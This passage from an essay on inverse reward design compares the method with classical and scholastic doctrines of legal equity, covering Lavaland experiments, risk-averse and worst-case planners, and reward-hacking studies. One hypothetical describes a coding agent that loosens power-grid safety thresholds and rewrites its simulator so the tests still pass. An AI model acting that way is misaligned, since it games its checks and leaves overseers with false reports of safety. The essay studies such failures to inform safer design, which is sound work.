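The other two conditions removed the lava indicator, and each kind of ground produced noisy readings on 50 features. The simulated designer, who had forgotten that lava might exist, wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples turned the raw readings into rewards. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Both methods give lava an essentially arbitrary value.

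With indicators, the cautious robot avoided lava better than the literal one and headed for the deceptive squares less often. With raw readings the results were much the same, although none of the robot's features represented lava. Many different weightings of the 50 readings would have fitted the training maps equally well, and some would have penalised lava.

The classifier made the task much harder for every method. The literal agent did worse because, on a map with many lava squares, the classifier had a fair chance of misclassifying at least one as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it worked from behaviour on terrain that the classifier had already labelled. It had to find a linear reward on the raw readings that matched this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. Finding the reward is much easier with the linear formula.

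These were early results on small maps, and the measure favours caution, since a robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly. The authors also chose their planner through a preliminary comparison that used the feature encodings of two of the four conditions, which may have made the planner look better than it was. They admit that the robot avoids good novelties, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones, and they expected the main remedy to be asking the designer further questions.

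The experiment also can't show how much of the agent's caution came from the inference and how much from the planner. It compared a literal agent with one that had both the inference and a cautious planner, but didn't test the inference with an averaging planner.

### Separating the inference from the caution

Later studies help fill this gap. In the 2018 experiments described earlier, Ratner and colleagues used the inference without caution and planned for the average reward, so caution does not explain the lower regret they found on new maps. The inference also reduced regret when they applied it to a single reward designed for all the maps at once, though designing a reward for each map separately still worked better.

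Averaging could work here because the designers set a weight for each of the five kinds of terrain in the grid task, so nothing on the new maps was as unfamiliar as lava.

In follow-up studies on the grid task, designing separately for each map took 26% less time and led to 44% less regret on average across a wider range of maps. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five on every map, the designer has to weigh them all at once even when designing separately, and with only two, the trade-off is easy with either method. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

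Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared cautious and averaging planners that used the same posterior. The program was run in batches of simulated environments. Between batches, it improved its posterior by asking a simulated person, who knew the intended reward, which of several rewards worked best. Liampas tested planning for the worst case in each state, using 10 and 100 sampled rewards. He also tested taking each state's average reward and subtracting 1 or 100 times its variance, a measure of how widely the sampled rewards differ.

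Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance between reward and certainty. This version consistently chose routes with more certain rewards than the averaging planner did, but it earned much less while the posterior was still wide. The shortfall vanished abruptly at about the point where the averaging planner became optimal too. By then the intended reward was almost certain, so there was little variance left to subtract.

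When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the program needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were there from the start. During the most uncertain period, the cautious planner's rewards had almost half the variance of the averaging planner's.

Penalising variance differs from worst-case planning because it counts unexpectedly high rewards against a route. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth 0 or +20. Route L is then better than S under both candidates, so a worst-case planner takes it. But the lava step has a variance of 100, far more than its average of 10, so a planner that subtracts the variance goes round the lava. Liampas describes a related failure as "blindness to success", in which the program stays in states with little uncertainty instead of pursuing its goal. With a large enough penalty, a planner might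 even choose a certain harm over an uncertain benefit.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that uncertainty has to affect planning. The method estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among five learned value estimates and among three simulated people who rate the agent's actions, but it does not infer a designer's intentions. In a small grid with a deceptively rewarding trap, an ordinary learning agent visited the trap 16.2 times. Adding the five estimates reduced this to 14.8, and adding the simulated raters reduced it to 13.5. Visits fell to about zero only when the agent also marked down uncertain rewards. When the markdown used only the estimates' disagreement, 4 visits remained, and when it used only the raters' disagreement, 9 remained.

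Singha had programmed one of the raters to be five times as erratic about the trap as about anything else, so the raters' disagreement partly revealed the trap's location. That can't explain the fall to 4 visits, which occurred when the agent used only its own estimates. It is less clear how well the cautious agent did its job. Its true return of −4.0 was better than the ordinary agent's −19.8, but it is exactly the return from taking forty steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal. Its observed return of 9.1, however, suggests that it did reach the goal.

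The formula for marking down rewards has a weakness too. It scores an action as

average value / ( 1 + λ(α σₘ + β σₕ) ),

where σₘ and σₕ measure the two kinds of disagreement and λ, α and β set how much they count. Singha proves that more disagreement lowers the score when the average value is positive. When the value is negative, dividing it by a larger number brings it closer to zero and so raises the score. Route L has an average value of −0.3 and a great deal of disagreement about lava. With Singha's settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5) and no disagreement among raters, its score rises to about −0.03, and the lava looks even better than it did to the averaging planner.

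### Worst cases without a posterior

Worst-case planning needs only a set of rewards to guard against, without probabilities for them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* defines this set as every reward whose correlation with the specified reward is r in the situations that a reference policy (some existing way of behaving) visits. The agent then maximises its value under the worst reward in the set.

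The paper adjusts every reward in the set so that the reference policy scores zero on average, with a standard deviation of one. This builds in a reference point much like the training behaviour that worked best in Lavaland. The worst-case value of a new policy then has an exact form:

r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the policy's average specified reward after the adjustment, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the policy differs from the reference policy in how it divides its time among situations. If the true reward belongs to the set and the new policy visits only situations that the reference policy visits, its true improvement is at least this large. For example, if m = 1 and χ² = 2, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.46 when r is 0.9. When r is 0.5, it gives −0.37, so the new policy might be worse than the reference policy.

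Correlation puts no limit on the reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. The agent therefore must not cross lava unless the reference policy already does. Restricting the set of possible rewards to weighted sums of known features makes the worst cases more realistic, but this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward used features the agent had not trained on.

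The authors tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering grid and a language model trained from feedback. The method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that takes the specified reward as correct but penalises departures from the reference policy, and it remained competitive on the true reward. Its worst-case advantage is partly built in, since it maximises worst-case return. It also requires a value for r, and the authors know of no principled way to choose one. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values of r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

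They also found a practical problem for any cautious agent, which is that it has to recognise when a situation is new. Both methods train a second network to estimate how often the reference policy visits each situation. In the earlier method this network had too little training, and the agent strayed into situations the reference policy never visited. More training greatly reduced this. In the pandemic and glucose tasks the network flagged no unfamiliar situations, and the researchers could not rule out that it had missed some.

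### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

In Lavaland, the worst a robot can do is destroy itself. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider much more capable agents. Their results apply to objectives that score outcomes and are fixed before the agent learns about its environment, whether a person writes them or a program learns them from feedback.

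They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the value that results when a highly capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. They expect this value to be far lower, because the agent may change the world beyond recognition. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the two, so on this definition the danger comes from the agent's competence.

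Their example is a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could correct either fault after seeing it, but the authors argue that there are too many possible faults to list beforehand.

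Their main theorem sets a minimum for how much information about the intended reward a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p accounts for the need for a contingency plan. The objective has to identify many acceptable outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable. For the coding agent, the authors suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

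The minimum depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are. Suppose p is one in a billion, the safety threshold is 0.5, and pursuing an unrelated objective yields about 0.01 (including the theorem's allowance for variation). D is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes, which is hardly prohibitive. The paper's much larger figures require acceptable outcomes to be far rarer than this.

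The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but knowing one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. In Lavaland, by contrast, a few terrain weights determine the value of every route, so a little evidence reveals something about many outcomes.

The theorem can apply even to cautious, worst-case planning. If a program works out the lowest plausible value of every outcome in advance, those values are a fixed objective. Where the theorem's assumptions hold, this objective needs as much information as any other.

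Limiting the agent helps. Suppose a penalty keeps the agent close enough to behaviour that is harmless even without any knowledge of the intended reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about that reward can then produce better results than acting with none. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early. Such limits also reduce the good an agent can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the agent works, using the designer's feedback, answers to the agent's questions and what it observes. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

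## The view that equity recovers the lawgiver's intention, as the method does

One sentence in Aristotle's account of equity, in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, could almost describe inverse reward design. Aristotle argues that every law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct in every case, so lawgivers go by the usual one. When a case does not fit the law, he thinks it right to correct the law by saying, in W. D. Ross's translation, "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". The correction should also match the provision that the legislator would have written if he had known of the case. Aristotle compares such a ruling to a builder's lead ruler, used for Lesbian mouldings, that bent to fit the stone.

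The judge in this passage asks what the legislator would have said about a case he never considered, not which outcome the judge himself would prefer. A robot using inverse reward design must answer the same question about its designer and the lava, and in both cases the answer is hypothetical. The designer had no wish about lava because she never thought of it, yet the method assumes that her intended reward gives it some weight. Aristotle's legislator likewise has no actual intention about the case, only the one he would have formed if he had considered it.

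The passage does not prove that Aristotle thought equity was mainly about intentions. Sucre (2013), in *Aristotle's Conception of Equity in Context*, points out that modern writers have used it both to defend judges' discretion and to demand that judges defer to the legislature. Sucre thinks that such readings attribute features of later legal systems to Athens. He argues that Aristotle's model was Athenian arbitration, and that equity is the kind of justice closest to friendship. The end of Aristotle's chapter gives Sucre some support, because it describes the equitable man as someone who tends to take less than his share even when the law is on his side, which has nothing to do with what a legislator meant. The idea that equity consists in recovering an intention owes at least as much to lawyers who read Aristotle some eighteen centuries later as to Aristotle himself.

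### How equity became a doctrine of intention

According to Maniscalco's *Interpretatio ex aequo et bono*, medieval lawyers did not connect the equity they found in Roman law with Aristotle's. One passage of Justinian's Code required judges to prefer equity to strict law, but another allowed only the emperor to interpret between the two. By the thirteenth century most lawyers had reconciled these passages by taking the first to mean written equity. On this reading, a judge should prefer an equitable written rule to a harsh one, but could not correct the wording of either.

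The change began in the early fifteenth century, when Leonardo Bruni made a new Latin translation of Aristotle's *Ethics* and rendered *epieikeia* with a phrase Roman lawyers had used, "the equitable and good". In 1508 the humanist Guillaume Budé argued that the equity of Roman law was the same as Aristotle's. The Roman jurist Mario Salamoni concluded from this in 1525 that if equity corrects written rules, it cannot itself be one of them. It must either interpret the rules or amend them, and Salamoni left amendment to the legislator. A judge could interpret a law equitably by preferring the lawgiver's will to the letter, and could add words only if the legislator would clearly have added them. Most legal writers on equity followed Salamoni until well into the seventeenth century.

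Salamoni's division suits machines rather well. A program may act on what its designer probably meant, but if the designer's wishes need changing, the designer should be the one to change them.

The weakness of his account was that medieval lawyers already had rules for stretching or narrowing a law's words to fit its maker's intention, and Maniscalco notes that the new doctrine of equity seemed to add nothing to them. The theologians had kept equity distinct from interpretation. Cajetan, who wrote a commentary on Aquinas between 1507 and 1517, held that equity prevents injustice and does not depend on what the legislator intended, and Maniscalco reads Aquinas the same way.

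### Suárez on what the lawgiver did not mean to command

The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez brought the two traditions together in *De Legibus* (1612), a treatise on law whose sixth book deals with interpretation and change. He says a law can fail to apply to a case for either of two reasons. The case may lie outside the lawgiver's power, since no human ruler can oblige people to do wrong. Or it may lie outside only his will, when he could have bound people but the circumstances show that he did not mean to.

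Virt (2013), in *Moral Norms and the Forgotten Virtue of Epikeia*, quotes the Latin passage in which Suárez sets out three uses of equity. According to Suárez, people may depart from the letter of the law to avoid doing something wrong, to escape a harsh and unjust burden, or because they conjecture that the lawgiver did not want to bind them, even though he could have. The last use is the closest in this literature to inverse reward design. Llobera explains in *El pensamiento de Francisco Suárez sobre la interpretación, cese y cambio* that the evidence for such a conjecture comes from the circumstances, and above all from practice, the kind of government and how people customarily interpret similar laws.

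Suárez also noticed that the reader of a law is supposed to settle what its words mean by looking to the lawgiver's mind, but only the words reveal that mind. His answer to this puzzle, as Llobera reports it, is that when the same words could have come from several intentions, the reader should use everything known about the law's circumstances to work out which one produced them. Inverse reward design does the same numerically when it applies Bayes' rule to the reward the designer wrote.

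That answer concerned ambiguous words, which a reward function does not have. The specified reward gives lava a definite number, and the only doubt is whether the designer would stand by it. Later canon lawyers used this distinction to separate equity from other interpretation. Anaklet Reiffenstuel, whom Maniscalco quotes, wrote in 1700 that ordinary interpretation deals with obscure or ambiguous words, while in equity the words are clearly universal and the doubt is whether the legislator would, or even could, have included the case. By this test, inverse reward design addresses a problem that is entirely one of equity.

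Suárez also made equity easier to compare with inverse reward design. Aquinas had treated equity as a virtue, and it is hard to see how a grid-world robot could have one. Virt complains that Suárez reduced the virtue to a sophisticated way of interpreting laws that are too general, but a program might be able to interpret in that way. According to Pérez (2017), in *La epiqueya en la visión de Francisco Suárez*, Suárez thought that the understanding first judges that the law does not apply in this case, and the will then follows that judgement and acts against the law's words. Neither step requires a special virtue. The Lavaland robot similarly divides the work between inference and a planner.

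### The parts side by side

| In equity | In inverse reward design | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the law | The specified reward | A lawyer may learn something from the choice between two wordings with the same effect in usual cases; the program learns nothing |
| The usual cases | The training environment | A designer can run tests, while a lawgiver relies mostly on experience |
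| The lawgiver's intention | The intended reward | An intention concerns one law; an intended reward ranks every outcome |
| Clinging to the letter | The literal agent | Aquinas calls it a vice in a person, but a machine does it by default |
| Circumstances, practice and custom | The prior | A judge can go and look for these; someone has to give the program its prior |
| Judging that the law does not bind, then acting | The posterior, then the planner | The judge reaches a verdict, while the program keeps several candidates and their probabilities |

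An example of Sucre's shows how heavily the inference depends on the prior. A law allows only vehicles with petrol or diesel engines on the highway, to keep off bicycles and other slow, unsafe vehicles. When someone later builds an electric car, a judge who knows this purpose allows it on the highway.

Suppose a program is given the same law, and every vehicle the lawmakers knew was either fast with a combustion engine or slow without one. "They want combustion engines" and "they want fast vehicles" then explain the law equally well, because both would have allowed the same vehicles onto the road. The inference therefore does not change their relative odds from the prior. If the prior includes something like Suárez's practice and custom, such as the knowledge that highway rules are usually about speed and safety, the program will favour allowing the electric car. Otherwise it can only report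 that the law does not settle the matter.

The program also leaves out the fact that the lawmakers wrote "petrol or diesel" when they could have written "fast". Suárez would have considered this choice, since he held that the words are the principal sign of the lawgiver's will. The choice may be some evidence that the lawmakers cared about engines, or they may have made it only because engines are easier to check than speed. A richer model of how people choose words could account for this, but the model in the 2017 paper compares only the behaviour that each reward would cause.

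### Whether the method treats the designer as mistaken

The comparison seems to fail on the question of blame. Inverse reward design uses β to allow for the designer's mistakes, whereas Aquinas, in *Epieikeia*, denies that applying equity means finding any fault with the lawgiver's work. Cruz Cruz (2008), in *Reconducción práctica de las leyes a la ley natural*, also holds that equity need not discredit the legislator. Aristotle is less consistent. He says that the error lies in the nature of the matter, not in the law or the legislator, but a few lines later he says that the legislator "has erred by oversimplicity".

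The method does not, however, require the designer to have made a mistake. On the grass map, with its six-step dirt route D and four-step grass route G, a perfect designer corresponds to letting β grow without limit. The program's probability that she minds about grass then approaches 1, but its probability that lava is dangerous stays at the prior's 10%, as it would with a careless designer, because neither training route crosses lava. This agrees with Aristotle's first remark, that the trouble comes from the matter itself.

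β does affect how much weight the program gives the designer's reward in the usual cases. Suppose the prior probability that she minds about grass is only 2%, and β is 1. When she writes the reward that sends the robot along D, the probability rises to about 4%. The expected value of D is then −0.60, and that of G is about −0.57. A planner that maximizes expected value will therefore take the grass route, even on the map for which the designer wrote her reward. The program has inferred that she probably made a mistake. Aquinas would say that it had judged the law to be badly made, which he says equity does not do.

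With β at 20, the same reward raises the probability to 53%, and the robot keeps to the dirt. A worst-case planner keeps to the dirt at either value of β, as long as it still treats a dislike of grass as plausible. So the method comes closest to equity when it treats the designer as reliable in the cases she had in mind and as possibly mistaken only in the others. That assumption is risky, because a high β does the most damage when the designer did make a mistake. A lawgiver's subjects run the same risk when they presume that a law is sound in ordinary cases.

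### Exceptions left out on purpose

A difference that is harder to resolve concerns cases the lawgiver did foresee. Aquinas thought that even a lawgiver who could think of every case should leave the rare ones out of the law, to avoid confusion. Such a lawgiver can know about a case, want an exception for it, and write nothing. The designer in the 2017 model has no reason to do that, because a complicated reward has no disadvantage for her over a simple one. If she had wanted an exception for a case she knew about, she would probably have written it, so the program infers from her silence that she did not want one.

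Suppose the besieged city's council debated the law on the gates, and someone asked what would happen if defenders were caught outside with the enemy behind them. The council still passed a law that says only that the gates must stay shut. A law with a written exception would have been 3 points better if the council wanted such men let in, and 3 points worse if it wanted the gates shut even then, perhaps for fear of a trick. The two possibilities start at even odds, β is 1, and the council could have passed only these two laws. The first line of the table gives the method's answer. The other lines give its answer if each written exception also makes the law worse by causing some confusion.

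| Cost of writing the exception | Chance of the plain law if the council wants the men let in | Chance of the plain law if it wants the gates shut | Resulting probability that it wants them let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 47% |

A program that assumed the case had never come up would have stayed at 50%. Learning that the council had discussed the case makes the program 95% sure the gates should stay shut. A record of everything the designer considered, which should make her intentions clearer, can therefore mislead the program if she deliberately left some cases out.

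Aristotle's formula asks what the lawgiver would say if present and what he would have put into the law had he known of the case. The two answers usually agree, but here they differ. If the council were present at the gate, it might well say "open", yet it knew of the case and put nothing about it into the law. The program infers what the council would say at the gate from what it put into the law, and this inference fails when the council left a case out for some reason other than failing to foresee it.

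The table suggests repairing the model of the designer by including her dislike of complexity. Bayes' rule allows this, but the program needs a value for how strong that dislike was, which it cannot infer from her reward. If the value is too low, the program treats omissions made for brevity as refusals. If it is very high, the program learns nothing from omissions. Yet omissions are sometimes meaningful because, as Cicero's advocate for the letter rightly argued, lawmakers who want exceptions often write them.

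A lawgiver may also have been silent about a case because he wanted the rule to hold there even though it does no good. Pérez quotes Suárez's warning that countless absurdities would follow if people could ignore a law whenever its reason did not apply to them. People who felt no need of fasting, for instance, would excuse themselves from the Church's fasts. Suárez thought people in such cases always have a more general reason to obey, part of which is that members of a community should act alike.

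The theologians distinguished such cases from those that call for equity. Maniscalco cites an example from Domingo de Soto, a mid-sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, about a law that forbids men of low birth to ride horses. If one of them will fall into enemy hands unless he escapes on horseback, he can conclude from equity that the law does not bind him. If he would merely be useful in the war as a rider, he needs a dispensation (permission from someone in authority). The law no longer serves its purpose in either situation, but obeying it does serious harm only in the first.

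In the formula, the more harm an unwritten exception would prevent, the less likely it is that the council wanted it, on the assumption that nobody would have forgotten to write down something so important. If the exception for the defenders is worth 6 points instead of 3, and writing it carries no penalty, the probability that the council wanted it falls from 5% to about 0.2%. Aquinas draws the opposite conclusion, that where the harm is evident, the lawgiver obviously intended something else.

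Both inferences are reasonable, but the designer and the lawgiver write for different readers. The designer in the model writes for a literal agent, which will follow her reward even when doing so causes a disaster she failed to mention, so she has to spell out the most serious exceptions first. Aquinas's lawgiver writes for people who have some equity themselves, so he can safely leave out the exceptions that any guard would see, which tend to be the ones where obedience would do the most obvious harm. If designers came to rely on machines to infer their intentions, they too could start leaving out obvious exceptions, and the assumption that they write for a literal agent would no longer hold.

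## The view that equity answers to the common good, which the method lacks

If Aquinas's commentator Cajetan was right that equity does not depend on what the legislator intended, a machine that perfectly recovers its designer's intention does only part of what an equitable person does. An equitable person also asks whether acting on that intention would be just.

Aquinas gives this view a good deal of support. In New Advent's *Question 96. The power of human law*, his discussion of the besieged city starts from the purpose of law and turns to the lawgiver's intention only later. He says that every law aims at the common welfare and gets "the force and nature of law" from that aim, so people should not obey a law where doing so would harm the community. The lawgiver's intention supports the same conclusion because Aquinas assumes that the lawgiver was also aiming at the common welfare. He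 ranks intention above the letter of the law in his question on *Epieikeia*, but in his argument about the besieged city, the law loses its force because of the harm it would do.

Inverse reward design does not test the designer's intent against the common good. A citizen is free to disobey a law that damages the community, but a machine using this method could not infer that it has no obligation to follow its designer's wishes.

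### A designer who does not mind harming others

Suppose a tannery owner has a robot that disposes of waste. At her first site, the robot can take the waste to a treatment works, which costs 3, or tip it into a ditch, which costs 1 but fouls one neighbour's well. The owner either counts fouled water as a loss of 4 for each household affected or does not care about it. The program initially assigns a 90% probability to her caring, and β is 1.

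She writes a reward that sends the waste to the ditch. She would do this 12% of the time if she minded and 88% of the time if she did not, so the probability that she minds falls to 55%. She then writes separate rewards for two more sites of the same kind, and these also send the waste to the ditch. Her next site is beside a river that supplies twenty households. Tipping waste into the river costs 1, and sending it to the treatment works still costs 3.

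| Rewards she has written | Probability that she minds | Expected cost of using the river | Chance that a worst-case planner with ten sampled rewards uses the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 73 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 45 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 14% | 12 | 22% |
| 3 | 2% | 2.7 | 80% |

After the owner has written three rewards, a planner that averages over what she might have intended pours the waste into the river, and a cautious planner usually does the same. The program has inferred her intention correctly, because she does not care about the households. Early on, uncertainty about what she wanted protected them. Each reward she wrote reduced that uncertainty, which made the program more dangerous to the households.

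Aquinas lists three ways a human law can be unjust by working against human good. A ruler may impose burdens out of greed or vanity, exceed his authority, or spread burdens unequally even though he means to serve the community. Aquinas calls such laws "acts of violence rather than laws". They do not bind in conscience, except perhaps where disobedience would cause scandal or disorder. The tannery owner's instruction resembles a law made out of greed.

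The method's defenders can fairly reply to this example that equity does not deal with unjust laws either. As Kincaid (2019) notes in *The Virtue of Equity and the Contemporary World*, it deals only with just laws that would do harm in a particular case. Aquinas has other arguments for resisting bad rulers. If people applying equity can presume that the lawgiver is decent, people using inverse reward design can presume the same about the designer.

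A small change to the example weakens this answer. Suppose that none of the earlier sites had a ditch, and that the owner's rule, to use the cheapest disposal, harmed nobody at any of them. The rule was then sound for the usual cases. The river is a rare case in which the rule would do serious harm, but the owner, if asked, would say to use the river. Using the river is then the right answer to Aristotle's question about what the legislator would have said, but the wrong one to Aquinas's question about the common welfare.

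In this version the robot has learned nothing about the owner's attitude to fouled water. It is still 90% sure that she minds, so it goes to the treatment works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that an uncertain robot could ask for help, but here asking would make things worse. The owner would truthfully say that she doesn't mind, and the robot would poison the river.

Kincaid describes equity in Aquinas as both a virtue and a standard, a justice above the written law that each law must meet. Inverse reward design can use the intended reward to correct the specified reward, but it has no comparable standard for correcting the intended reward.

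### Whose good the reward includes

Someone who refuses to return a sword to an owner who has gone mad protects people who were not party to the deposit. In the 2017 paper, the intended reward is that of a single engineer, Alice, so other people count only as far as she cares about them.

The mathematics allows for a designer who cares a great deal about everyone's welfare, and a feature can count injuries to strangers as easily as steps on grass. If Alice is benevolent but forgets to mention strangers, the program can remain uncertain about them, as it did about the lava. For a well-meaning designer, then, the method may lead to much the same actions as a concern for the common good.

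The strangers' safety still depends on Alice or on whoever chose the prior. Removing every candidate reward that puts no penalty on poisoning people would protect them from any designer. In the tannery example, the probability that the owner minds would then stay at 100% whatever she wrote. The river would be safe, but the program would be wrong about the owner. The protection would come from the person who drew up the list of candidates, who would in effect have made a law that the owner cannot change.

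One could also infer a reward for each person affected and combine the results, but preferences do not always combine into a consistent ranking. Suppose the three districts of the besieged city disagree about whether to open the gates, keep them shut or send out a rescue party.

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | open | rescue party | shut |
| East | rescue party | shut | open |
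| South | shut | open | rescue party |

Two of the city's three districts would rather open the gates than send a rescue party, two would rather send a rescue party than keep the gates shut, and two would rather keep the gates shut than open them. Whatever the city does, most districts would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. When there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The method must follow any preference that everyone shares, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person decide everything.

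A reward ranks outcomes and also gives the size of the differences between them. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that these sizes can help combine people's values. If each person and the community as a whole choose consistently when outcomes are uncertain, and the community is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the community's values must be a weighted sum of the members' values. But the theorem does not supply the weights, and inverse reward design cannot either.

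Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that can take either the path or the drive. Over many trials, Ann writes a reward that leads to the path 88% of the time, and Ben writes one that leads to the drive 73% of the time. These figures determine only the product of β and the strength of each person's preference, which is about 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben. If β is 1 for both, the path wins by 1. But if Ann is a careful designer with a β of 4 and Ben a careless one with a β of 0.5, her preference has a strength of 0.5 and his a strength of 2, so the drive wins by 1.5. Both assumptions about β fit the evidence equally well. Assuming the same β for everyone would decide the result, but it would give more weight to people who make fewer mistakes.

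Such a sum would also leave out the households by the river unless someone asked them, because they have never written a reward.

Aquinas does not face this problem in the same form, because he does not build the common good out of preferences. He holds that a sovereign's will makes law only if it agrees with reason, and presumably the same condition would apply to the combined wills of ten thousand citizens. But he still needs someone to judge what the common good requires, and people disagree about that too.

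### Whether a weighted sum can express the common good

Inverse reward design, as the 2017 paper presents it, scores behaviour by a weighted sum of features. Welfarism, a view common among economists and utilitarian philosophers, holds that an outcome's value depends only on how well off individuals are, and its simplest version adds up their welfare. Many followers of Aquinas think the common good is a different kind of thing from a sum of individual welfare.

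Those who hold this view can rely on Aquinas's remark, quoted in *St Thomas Aquinas and the Idea of the Common Good*, that the good of the realm and the good of an individual differ "under a formal aspect" as well as in the number of people concerned. *The Natural Law Theory of St. Thomas Aquinas* takes him to mean that a law must serve the interests people have as members of the community. On this reading, private interests do not become the common good just because they are added together, or even because everyone happens to have them.

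Goyette (2013), in *On the Transcendence of the Political Common Good*, explains the difference with examples. Everybody wants to be healthy, but I want my health and you want yours, so health is common only in the sense that one word covers both. Friends who share a bottle of wine do not strictly have a common good either, since each glass one of them drinks leaves less for the others. An army's victory is a common good, because it is one thing that all the soldiers pursue together and no soldier has less of it when the others have it too.

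The legal philosopher John Finnis makes a similar point about friendship in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aquinas' Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*. Each friend wants the other to do well for that friend's own sake, and so has a reason to want his own welfare for his friend's sake. Finnis concludes that the good they share is neither friend's own good nor the two "merely summed".

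A welfarist can try to put this into numbers. Let each friend's happiness be what he has for himself plus half the other's happiness. If the two have a and b for themselves, their total happiness S satisfies

S = a + b + S/2,

so S = 2(a + b). Friendship has doubled the total, but it has made no difference to which outcome is best, since whatever makes a + b largest makes S largest too. That is precisely the reduction Finnis rejects. The welfarist can go on to add a separate term for the friendship itself, which both friends enjoy. Victory is easier still, because a single feature can be 1 if the city survives and 0 if it falls. A weighted sum of features does not have to be a sum over people.

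The Thomists also disagree about what the common good of a political community is, which affects how easily a designer could describe it. According to Goyette, Finnis thinks it is limited and instrumental, consisting of the justice and peace that families and individuals need to live well in private. Goyette thinks it is the virtuous life of the whole community. One could imagine features for violence, theft and unfair dealing, but it is much harder to think of one for a community's virtue. *Common Good*, an encyclopedia article, cites a definition by Pope John XXIII, the "sum total" of the social conditions that help people to perfect themselves. This looks rather like a list of features, though it adds up conditions rather than amounts of satisfaction.

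A simple sum of costs also fails to account for fairness. Suppose a city of a hundred households has to repair its walls. It can take 1 from each household, or 9 from each of only ten households, which costs 90 in total because there are fewer payments to collect. The second plan has the lower sum. Aquinas, who requires burdens to be proportionate, would call it unjust if the ten were no better able to pay than anyone else. A welfarist can square each household's cost before adding, so that heavy burdens count for more. The equal plan then scores 100 and the unequal one 810.

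The welfarist seems to win this part of the argument, at least where outcomes are concerned. Anyone who can rank a finite list of outcomes consistently can express the ranking in numbers, if necessary by giving each outcome its own feature. But a program with a separate feature for every outcome could not learn much from a designer, because it could infer nothing from her view of one outcome about any other. Marklund and colleagues made much the same assumption in their theorem, which is why a safe objective needed so much information. Using only a few features makes the inference practical, but those features are likely to leave out some of what a community needs.

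Some of Aquinas's ethics does not concern outcomes. Finnis stresses that Aquinas defines an act by what the person intends. Someone may strike an attacker to stop him, foreseeing but not intending his death, while someone else may strike the same blow in order to kill. The features in a reward function describe what happens, so both blows would get the same score. Finnis also says that certain prohibitions, such as the one against intentionally killing the innocent, have no exceptions, even for rulers. In a sum with finite weights, enough small benefits could outweigh a killing, unless the designer imposes the prohibition as a separate constraint. Intention may matter less for machines, since the households by the river need clean water whatever the robot intends.

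### Whether a machine can be the judge

Even a machine with a good description of the common good might not be equitable, because for Aquinas equity, or epikeia, is a virtue of the person who judges. He calls it the most important part of legal justice, if legal justice includes following the lawmaker's intention as well as the letter of the law. Epikeia also directs legal justice. Kincaid adds that an equitable person needs both a steady will to give everyone their due and gnome, the ability to judge by higher principles.

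In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue that no machine can have the practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, that Aristotle thought a good judge needs. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine could reach the level of a nice teenager, who wants to do right and usually does, but cannot yet tell when to break a rule or which of two good principles should give way. They imagine someone who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets a chance to fulfil a lifelong wish to hear the band Primus. A teenager might insist on keeping the promise, where an adult might see that it can give way.

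They doubt that training could produce this kind of judgement. Suppose developers train a system on examples of respect for persons and fairness, and a hospital then has to choose between the two. A third set of examples could teach the system which principle to apply, but the system would then need a way to determine when to trust the third set. As they see it, the system has no master objective to rank the others. Inverse reward design does have one, since its weights put every feature on a single scale. But the weights come from the designer and stay the same from case to case, whereas a wise person gives fairness more weight in some cases than in others.

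This argument depends heavily on Groff and Symons's definition of phronesis as a power that no program can reproduce. They acknowledge that little of what they say will persuade a Kantian or a utilitarian. If they are right, a program could still make good decisions without exercising phronesis. Their main example, DeepMind's 2022 chatbot Sparrow, is also dated. Sparrow followed 19 rules and could not settle conflicts between them, but some developers now aim for something broader than a list of rules.

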